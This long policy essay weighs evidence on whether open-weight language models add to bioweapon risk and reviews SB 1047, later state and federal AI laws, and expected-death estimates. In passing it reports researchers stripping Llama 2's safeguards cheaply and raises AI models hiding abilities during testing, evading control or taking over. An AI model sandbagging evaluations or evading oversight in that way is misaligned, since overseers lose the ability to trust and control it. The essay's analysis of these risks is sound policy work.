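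The most damaging conclusion in 1a3orn's essay is that nothing in this chain of citations, apart from Anthropic's private tests, could have shown that open models were safe. Researchers who ask only whether a chatbot gives out alarming information will get the same answer whether or not the chatbot adds to the danger. 1a3orn also imagined a world in which nobody invented modern search engines until 2020, where the hackathon paper's remarks about ease and feasibility would serve equally well as a case against Google.

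The substitution principle can be too strict, though. Several readers objected that information can be public and still hard to use. A person could learn to build a web application from free tutorials, but a chatbot will write one for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that AI's effect on the risk depends on the scenario. Knowing that an attack is possible without a model is therefore not enough to judge how much a model would help.

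The audit is persuasive about the evidence on biology but less persuasive about the GovAI paper as a whole. 1a3orn, who was unpaid, checked only the biological citations, and the paper's argument about attackers and defenders doesn't rely on them. The blogger's choice of topic also helped make biology central to the debate over open models.

### A hundred anthrax attacks or one pandemic

1a3orn doesn't think passing both tests would settle the matter, because the benefits of open models count too. The blogger claims that cures for several cancers could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters.

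Critics objected that this was the wrong disaster to consider. One commenter pointed to Covid-19 and reported that people in biosecurity think the worst outcomes would be closer to billions of deaths or the end of civilisation. The commenter was not sure those people were right, because their public arguments leave out the dangerous details. Someone who co-wrote the hackathon paper added that the important comparison was with highly transmissible agents, which can cause a pandemic from a single transmission event.

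1a3orn answered that at least one of the papers had used anthrax as an example. The blogger also conceded that if future open models contributed substantially to the risk of something like Covid, that would be part of a good argument for banning them. So neither side defended an absolute right to publish. They disagreed about which disaster to consider and whether anyone had shown that language models made it more likely.

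The choice of disaster changes how much evidence each side needs. Suppose an open model would save 10,000 lives by speeding up medical research. If the only danger is attacks that kill five people each, the model would have to cause 2,000 of them to cancel that benefit. If the danger is a pandemic that kills a million people, raising its probability by 1 percentage point would be enough. For a pandemic that kills a billion, an increase of one in 100,000 would be enough, and a hackathon could not detect a change that small even with 17,000 participants instead of 17.

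Critics who raise the stakes to billions of deaths therefore make their position very hard to refute by experiment. Sceptics cannot prove that the added risk is below one in 100,000, and the critics can say they don't have to prove it is higher. The fear may still be justified, but the useful evidence then concerns the separate steps of an attack, such as how many people attempt one and how often they fail at the laboratory work. On the first point, another commenter observed that nobody seems to have released an engineered pandemic on purpose, although it might not be very difficult. If hardly anyone wants to do it, better instructions add less risk. Gopal and colleagues would reply that making an attack look feasible could increase the number of attempts.

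The hackathon author also criticised the medical side of the comparison, calling it inconsistent to count the cures that future models might bring while judging the danger by present models. Biology is so dual-use that a model able to help cure cancer would probably also help someone working on a dangerous virus. 1a3orn replied that specialised biological models were much more likely than language models to be used for such research, and that a chatbot would speed up laboratory work only in a generic way, as a spreadsheet does. If so, chatbots pose less danger, but they also offer less medical benefit to weigh against even a modest number of attacks.

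### Current models and future ones

Several readers accused 1a3orn of attacking a claim that nobody had made. In a footnote to their first recommendation, Seger and colleagues say they are not claiming that existing models are too risky, and they make no prediction about the next generation. They say only that developers should assess a model's risks and be willing to hold it back if the risks outweigh the benefits.

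1a3orn admitted that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction, but found the paper inconsistent. Taken literally, the footnote is nearly a truism, since few people favour a release that does more harm than good. Elsewhere its authors call it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and want developers and policymakers to act immediately.

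Acting early is reasonable when a release cannot be undone. But a policy about future models needs evidence about them, such as a trend across several generations, and a single test of one 2023 model does not provide it. Supporters of openness also could not know which models the advocates of restriction would allow, and one commenter thought this uncertainty explained a substantial part of their worry.

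The hackathon author conceded that an internet-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and wrote that the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

The author held firm on future models, arguing that chatbots matter less as stores of facts than as cheap expert tutors that can explain how to design an experiment or interpret its results. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

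That is a stronger argument that language models can be useful for biology than that open models in particular should be restricted. The author thought that companies running models on their own servers could check customers' identities and filter dangerous requests, which would remove a significant part of the risk while keeping the benefits. 1a3orn answered that these hosted models already respond to the same laboratory questions, most of which a user can phrase innocently. The share of the risk that comes from public weights therefore depends on how well those controls work, which neither side had measured.

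### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Another SecureBio employee offered a different explanation for the thin public evidence. Specialists in biological risk often hold "information hazards", meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. The employee suggested that these specialists had formed their views partly from information they could not share. Gopal and colleagues similarly left out the detailed chat logs and blacked out the key steps in their diagram of results, though readers with a legitimate interest could ask for more.

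1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information has to be above reproach in everything it does show. 1a3orn suggested that it say in advance what evidence would change its mind, and pay trusted critics to work with it. The employee liked these suggestions but doubted that secrecy was so unusual, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Someone else in the discussion brought up Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, an example of how relying on secret intelligence can go wrong.

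The employee also set out the argument for liability step by step. First, language models without safeguards will soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests, if they do not already. Second, safeguards can keep finished models from doing harm, but anyone can remove them from public weights. Liability would therefore encourage companies to develop safeguards that users cannot remove, and to estimate misuse properly before a release. The employee thought that only the first step, the one sceptics dispute, depended on information too dangerous to publish.

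This kind of secrecy is defensible, but, as the employee acknowledged, outsiders cannot correct someone who misreads a secret example. The hydrogen-bomb case had the same problem with its sealed documents. The bird flu review handled it better, because an official board with dissenting members read the full papers and then published its reasons. In 2023, no comparable body reviewed the biosecurity researchers' secret material and reported to the public.

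### The charge that a funder paid for advocacy

1a3orn's most personal accusation concerned money. Most of the organisations in the chain of citations had received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. By the blogger's count, GovAI had received at least $5 million, the Center for AI Safety at least $4 million and SecureBio about $1.4 million. The overview's author had a $77,000 grant, and the hackathon paper also acknowledges the foundation's support.

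1a3orn offers two explanations in the essay. The foundation might have funded honest research that lacked the necessary comparison groups because of an oversight. Or the funders might have "got what they paid for", studies just respectable enough to cite in papers whose authors already wanted to ban open models. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie in between, and later made the essay's ending more tentative.

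People who knew Open Philanthropy's grantees rejected the second explanation. One had spent a year and a half working for a research organisation it funded, and could recall it requesting specific work only once, on an unrelated subject. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy had never asked anyone to study open models and biological risk. Others noted that it had also funded research on the opposite side. It had funded a paper arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk, as well as the institute that employed an author whom 1a3orn had cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

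No one in the exchange produced evidence that the funder dictated a conclusion, and its grants to sceptics are evidence against the idea. But a foundation can still shape a field by mostly funding people who already worry about the same danger. They will read and cite one another, and a weak experiment can be widely cited before any critic examines it. One commenter who broadly agreed with the essay blamed deference more than money, saying that AI safety researchers had felt biology lay outside their expertise and so took the headline results on trust. That seems the most likely explanation for why so many policy papers relied on an experiment without a control group.

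### What specialists and later reviewers made of the evidence

Biosecurity specialists did not all agree. Matsakis, reporting for the news site Semafor that November, found that AI researchers worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the practical objections of people who study such weapons for a living. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her that people tend to imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties users run into. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of each new strain of Covid-19, even though it was one of the most closely studied viruses in the world. An attacker would know far less about an untested virus. This uncertainty affects the severity of an attack as well as its probability, since someone trying to cause a pandemic may cause only a small outbreak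 or none.

Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had carried out the 150 hours of testing for Anthropic, was more worried. He said the models were much more capable at science than he had expected. He had seen results that the others had not, but Anthropic declined to discuss them further. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists took a middle position. He thought a tool fine-tuned for biology could pose a greater risk than a general chatbot, but that the physical work would remain very difficult.

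A more systematic assessment followed in February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, drew up six things that a study should cover if it is to show that open models add to a risk. They then checked seven published studies against the list. The hackathon paper did badly:

| What a study should cover | Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|
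| Who might do what with the model | Covered |
| The existing risk without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | Partly covered |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Missing |
| How easily society could defend against the new risk | Missing |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Missing |

The reviewers criticised the treatment of marginal risk for, among other things, omitting a comparison with the internet and giving no evidence that safeguards on closed models work. They also found no evidence that compulsory insurance would be feasible or effective. They scored the GovAI paper's section on cyberattacks, which did little better because it too offered no evidence of marginal risk.

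The reviewers stressed that an incomplete study may still be sound, but cannot demonstrate an added risk by itself. Some of them had a stake in the question because they worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That is hardly a reason to dismiss their criticism of the hackathon, since one author of the hackathon study had already conceded the main point. Controlled trials have since tested the claim directly. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) cautions that success on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory.

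Only one of the seven studies, on child sexual abuse material, covered everything on the list. It found that computer-generated images of this kind were still rare on the forums examined, that most came from versions of one open model, and that existing defences had clear weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues also judged that open models already added considerably to the risk of nonconsensual sexual images.

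The comparison is not quite fair to those who worry about pandemics, because researchers can count abuse images but nobody can wait for a few engineered pandemics before judging the risk. Still, in early 2024 the best evidence against open models concerned harms that a mass-casualty threshold would exclude, while the evidence about pandemics, the harm that most clearly met the threshold, was some of the weakest.

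## California's SB 1047 and laws that count deaths

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes, in February 2024, the same month Kapoor and colleagues reported that the evidence on open models and biology was weak. Unlike researchers, who had been able to leave the size of a catastrophe vague, legislators had to define it, because the definition would determine which risks a developer had to test for and which models it could not release. The governor vetoed the bill, but California and New York have since passed laws that set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

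### Critical harm in SB 1047

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers had to guard against "critical harm", which a model could cause or materially enable in four ways:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
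2. The model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
3. The model acts with little human oversight, does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, and causes mass casualties or the same amount of damage.
4. Some other harm to public safety occurs that is comparably grave.

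The bill did not define "mass casualties", so the state's lawyers could have argued for a dozen deaths and a developer for a thousand. The dollar figure was exact, but it did not apply to the first route. An attack like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would probably not have qualified however much it cost to clean the buildings, unless a court accepted it under the fourth route. A cyberattack that hurt nobody could qualify if its damage reached the dollar figure.

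### What developers had to do

The bill required a developer to secure a model against theft before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harm. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would also have 72 hours to report incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

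The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would assess this risk themselves and would not need official approval before a release, but the state attorney general could sue a developer that judged the risk badly.

The bill required developers to test for mass-casualty risks, but the attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation killed or injured even one person. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

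### The objections of open-weight developers

Fortune (2024) reported vocal opposition from Silicon Valley as the bill approached its final vote. Some opponents raised free-speech objections, but open-weight developers mostly complained that the bill required them to control models they had given away.

Early wording of SB 1047's shutdown rule covered all copies and derivatives of a model, but a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in an August 2024 Fortune essay that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might disappear. Meta objected to being held liable for what others did with a model after its release.

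Early drafts of SB 1047 also required a judgement that was hard to make about an open model. One had developers decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant ruling out hazardous capabilities with a margin of safety, even after other people modified the model. Another let developers determine, before training, whether the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A company that planned to publish weights would have had to predict what other people might do to a model it had not yet trained.

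Legislators addressed much of this. They limited the shutdown rule to copies that the developer controls and replaced both kinds of advance determination with a duty of reasonable care. Under the final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model and took on a developer's duties. The bill also reserved a seat for the open-source community on a new nine-member board that would approve changes to which models the law covered.

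The amendments did not solve the problem of cheap modification. Gopal and colleagues had removed Llama 2's safeguards for about $200, far less than $10 million. SB 1047 required the safety protocol to explain how the tests dealt with changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards. An open-weight developer therefore could not rely on its model's refusals and had to be able to argue that the model was not unreasonably dangerous without them, while a company that kept its weights private could count its safeguards in its favour. Developers also had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model, which is harder when users can alter it.

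The final definition of a derivative made matters worse. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which seems to be the opposite of the amendment's purpose. A court might have corrected this, but developers could not have been sure that it would.

The claim that open-weight developers could not comply with SB 1047 was fair about the early drafts but mostly wrong about the final one. Under the final version, they could have published any model that was safe enough without its safeguards. They would have had to keep the weights of any other model private, which restricts openness, but only because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

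### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

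Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not base his veto on the interests of open-weight developers. His first point, about model size, is strong for biology, because a model trained on genetic sequences can be far smaller than a chatbot and more useful for altering a virus. His second point, that the bill neglected sensitive data, is nearly the opposite of the argument for a severity threshold, since someone who thinks only mass death can justify restriction would be unlikely to raise it.

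### More than 50 people

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener tried to put those recommendations into law with his next bill, SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an overhaul of it in March 2026. The amended text, printed as Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

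Members of Congress have since proposed three federal bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them by the powers they would create. A dash below marks a detail missing from that comparison. The FRONTIER Act entry uses the text introduced in July 2026, not the later revision.

| | Killed or seriously injured | Damage | Weapons named | Main duty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
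| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million, but not for the weapons route | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Test, audit, and do not release at unreasonable risk | Covered; shutdown only for copies the developer controls |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same four | Publish safety plans and risk assessments; report incidents | Covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same four | As SB 53, plus a filed disclosure statement | Covered; "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify |
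| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same four, and cyber | Disclosure and audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Covered; releasing weights can require a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | — | — | — | Approval before release | — |
| SAFE AI Act | — | — | — | Government testing and standards, with power to block | — |

The two state laws set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, at least 200 times lower than Volokh's threshold of tens of thousands of deaths. A gas leak in a crowded building could reach it, and a pandemic that killed a million people would exceed it by a factor of 20,000. The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo killed far fewer than 50 people but would very probably qualify because of the number injured.

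The laws also consider how the model contributes to the harm, not only the number of deaths. Under New York's definition, the model must give expert-level help with one of the four kinds of weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The four kinds of weapon do not include ordinary explosives, so a model that taught someone to build the truck bomb used in Oklahoma City would not pose a "catastrophic risk", even though that bombing killed 168 people, more than three times the threshold. SB 1047 might have covered that case under its fourth route.

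The later definition also requires all the casualties or damage to come from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 had allowed a series of cyberattacks to count together. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion from separate victims would not qualify, nor would one that contributed to 300 murders in separate incidents.

Pairing 50 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion in damage implies that each death or serious injury is as serious as $20 million in damage. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude. Before the amendment, New York paired $1 billion with 100 people, or $10 million per person.

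### How the laws treat information that is already public

Every definition whose text appears above makes some allowance for marginal risk. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. This exclusion is close to 1a3orn's substitution principle.

New York changed the test in two useful ways. First, the information must be public "in a substantially similar form", which answers the objection that scattered journal articles are no substitute for a tutor who explains them. Second, the other source must not be a foundation model, the general-purpose type behind chatbots. SB 1047 would have let a developer point to a smaller model, below the cost threshold, that already gave the same answers. New York's wording prevents this, so developers can't use each release to justify the next. The exclusion still leaves open the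 harder question of whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back.

### Where the number came from

The record contains little reasoning for the figures. The findings at the start of SB 1047 refer to "the most severe risks" without explaining why the threshold for them is $500 million. New York's findings include a long case for transparency but no explanation of why the threshold is 50 people.

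The threshold fell while the bills were under consideration. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, but by the time of a later analysis from the same committee, it was more than 50. New York's original law had used 100 or more, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

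New York's reason for changing is clearer, though unrelated to deaths. Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments aligned it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the text as a replacement taken from California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill of June 2026 largely followed the same state definitions, and the FRONTIER Act repeats the figures exactly. Legislators seem to have copied a number that companies were already complying with, so the agreement between these texts is weak evidence that 50 is the right threshold.

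### Lighter duties

Both state laws mainly require disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They largely choose what the plan contains, but New York can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it and up to $3 million for each later violation. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish little more than a release date, the intended uses and a way to contact them. New York exempts universities engaged in academic research.

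In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the law does not let the regulator reject it because a model is dangerous.

A lighter duty can justify a lower threshold. Publishing a risk assessment takes nothing away from users, and if the requirement proves pointless, the legislature can repeal it. Under the sliding-scale version of threshold deontology, a modest harm could justify a requirement this minor. A defender of openness could accept these laws and still hold that only a pandemic could justify a ban.

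Changes to the bills fit this pattern. New York's original law prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped the prohibition and halved the casualty threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the final law has a lower threshold and no audit requirement. Nobody seems to have described either change as a trade, and New York adopted its change along with the rest of California's text.

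The same reasoning suggests that a disclosure law should have a threshold much lower than 50 people. Fraud and synthetic abuse images are better documented than AI-assisted pandemics, and developers could report on them without limiting openness much. Yet the main assessment duties apply only to catastrophic risk. If legislators had set these thresholds to protect openness, they would probably have lowered them further once they gave up on restricting releases. They may have kept the focus on catastrophe because other laws already deal with fraud and abuse images, or because companies had already written plans about catastrophic risk.

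Accident reporting starts at a lower level of harm. In New York, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it injures one person. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require an injury, so a stolen copy of the weights would count. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm, but criticizes the fact that the government could still act only on large events. That arrangement seems sensible if the reports show officials when a large event is becoming likely, but not if they can do nothing with the warning.

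### From disclosure to blocking a release

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been offering to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft uses the number from California's disclosure law to limit a power to stop publication, so the argument that the number triggers only lighter duties no longer supports it. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that the draft let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

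The word "imminent" probably matters more than the number. If someone uses a model in an attack three years after its release, the risk was hardly imminent when the model was released. By the time an attack is imminent, the weights are already on other people's computers, so blocking the release achieves nothing. An imminence test would therefore rarely block open weights in time, though it could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw at short notice.

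The draft's reported list of dangers is also shorter than the one in the state laws. It includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is the only text discussed here that lists biological weapons without other weapons of mass destruction, and it would also allow the government to stop a release. That fits the idea that people concentrate on biology when they have to justify restriction, but the evidence is limited because cyberattacks are also on the list and this is one company's draft, known through press reports.

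The FRONTIER Act comes closer to weighing expected harm. Its definition of adequate safety requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Harms must be severe enough to count and are then weighted by their probability, much as in Gopal and colleagues' insurance scheme. But the test counts all of a model's expected benefits, including small conveniences, and only those harms to more than 50 people or above $1 billion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 1,000 lives through better medical advice, cause 2,000 deaths in scattered crimes and add 100 expected deaths from catastrophes. It would pass, because 1,000 exceeds 100, even though it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

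The two newest bills go further. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, as a full licensing system. They rate the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block releases. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a standard with no numerical threshold (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This lets officials respond to dangers nobody listed, but makes it harder for developers to know what they may publish.

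None of these bills would ban open weights as such, and the federal government has never found enough evidence to do so. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded, in a report President Biden had ordered, that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open models. Since then, apart from proposals against Chinese open models, the main change has been closer control of the most advanced models in general. Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does, and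 they report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

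## An estimate of the deaths from releasing a model that helps amateurs make bioweapons

The FRONTIER Act's test weighs benefits against catastrophic risk but gives no numbers for either. In mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that publishing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is the best argument for ranking biology first among the ways people could misuse open models, because the estimate is very large even after accounting for probability. Yet Greenblatt concluded that people worried about the largest risks from AI should not campaign against such releases.

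### From a small probability to 100,000 deaths

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological weapons. Anthropic kept the weights private. Greenblatt compared a world in which companies publish the weights of models this capable with one in which nobody does and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

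He expects most of the deaths to come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1 per cent, the sum is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

That is less than a third of his headline figure. If the pandemics are as deadly as Covid, reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33 per cent, or one in 300. Greenblatt does not set out the steps between the two numbers, but he notes that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so a few enormous events account for much of the average. In an invented example, one in five of these pandemics kills 200 million people and the rest kill 30 million, which makes the average toll 64 million. An added chance of 0.15 per cent a year then gives an expected toll of 96,000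 a year. His figures can therefore be reconciled, but only with assumptions about the worst pandemics, about which there is hardly any evidence.

He also worries that an early attack, if heavily covered in the media, might inspire imitators, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

To compare the deaths with economic benefits, Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which allows for the wider damage that pandemics do. This puts the yearly loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset it, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with offering the same model only through a company's servers, and he doubts that it would.

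### How much depends on the probability

Experience is unlikely to show whether the added chance is one in 300. Even if it is, there is a 97 per cent chance that ten years will pass without an extra pandemic, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence against the estimate. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true probability is ten or a thousand times smaller. The last column compares each result with a hypothetical harm that is certain to happen and kills 1,000 people a year in scattered incidents.

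| Added yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million | Expected deaths a year | Loss at $1–10 million per life | Compared with 1,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 100 times as many |
| 1 in 3,000 | 10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion | 10 times as many |
| 1 in 300,000 | 100 | $100 million to $1 billion | One-tenth as many |

The pandemic and the certain harm cause equal expected deaths when the added chance of a pandemic is one in 30,000. The pandemic therefore remains the greater expected harm if Greenblatt has overestimated the probability tenfold, but not if he has overestimated it a thousandfold. Volokh's severity threshold leaves out the probability of an attempt, so in all three rows the pandemic would qualify for restriction and the 1,000 certain deaths would not. The 500 deaths in 1a3orn's hundred anthrax attacks would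 exceed the expected pandemic deaths only in the last row.

Like a severity threshold, a count of expected deaths fails to account for harms that kill nobody, such as synthetic abuse images and most fraud. An analyst could add the losses from fraud by converting deaths into dollars, but few people would accept a dollar value for abuse images.

### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against a release

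Greenblatt would regard these releases as harmful on balance if biological attacks were the main thing at stake. He is more worried about future AI systems that can do all human mental work and might escape human control than about engineered pandemics. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected deaths, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

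Open weights could reduce the danger of takeover in two ways. Safety researchers outside the companies could fine-tune a powerful model however they liked, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. The public would see more clearly what AI can do, which might also help prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

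His figures make that seem less strange. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To prevent as many deaths as they cause in a year, the releases would have to reduce that total by 100,000, or one part in 16,000. To offset ten years of deaths, they would have to reduce it by one part in 1,600.

But by the same arithmetic, the expected toll of a year's releases would double if open weights increased the danger by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt accepts that they could increase it, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more powerful. Nobody can measure a change that small in either direction. Sceptics of the biological case object to multiplying an unmeasured probability by an enormous number of deaths, but Greenblatt's case for tolerating open models also depends on such a multiplication, with a larger number of deaths.

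He does not recommend publishing such models either. He describes doing so as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it did so on its own authority. He thinks an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, might be entitled to make the decision. He advises against spending political effort on opposing open models, because they are popular and a campaign against them would antagonise many people to stop something he thinks probably reduces the risk of takeover.

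He still wants campaigners to hold companies to their existing safety promises and criticise poor testing, and developers to remove virology from the training data. He guesses that removing it might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, even though a terrorist could train the model on it again. He thinks better screening of synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk from models at this level.

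His conclusion applies only to a limited range of capability. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can make AI research progress perhaps 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up the development of new bioweapons. His case would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models, since much of the benefit he expects from open weights would then not require publishing them.

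### Objections to his conclusion

One commenter thought Greenblatt had overestimated how much safety researchers use large open models. The commenter had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's two largest models, R1 and V3, and found little. Researchers, the commenter said, mostly worked with models a small fraction of the size. Casper and colleagues, however, use R1 as an example of what openness makes possible. If the commenter is right, developers could withhold their largest models and publish smaller ones with little harm to research. Small models also become dangerous later, and their developers can leave out biology more easily. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to research was quite uncertain, but he expected researchers to move to bigger models.

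Another commenter doubted there were enough capable terrorists. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for film-style terrorist plots, and the entries included many cheap ways to do great damage that nobody seems to have tried. Greenblatt replied that the shortage of terrorists reduces the risk substantially, but that his low probabilities require only a few slightly competent attempts. Someone else thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

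Other objections concern the risk of takeover. A surge in bioterrorism might impair a society's judgement just when it has to make decisions about powerful AI. Open weights would also give governments such as North Korea's a model they could not build themselves. And a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, causing its developer to release it by mistake. These objections matter more than the dispute about the number of terrorists, because a very small increase in the risk of takeover would cancel all the benefit Greenblatt claims.

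### Estimating the risk from lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) separately estimates how many people have various levels of scientific education, what share of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The report covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic.

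Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. This raises the number of people able to succeed from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, partly because he thinks an ordinary graduate is much less likely to try than someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. He gives each attack a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic, so these figures amount to about one competent attack every 20 years instead of one every 130.

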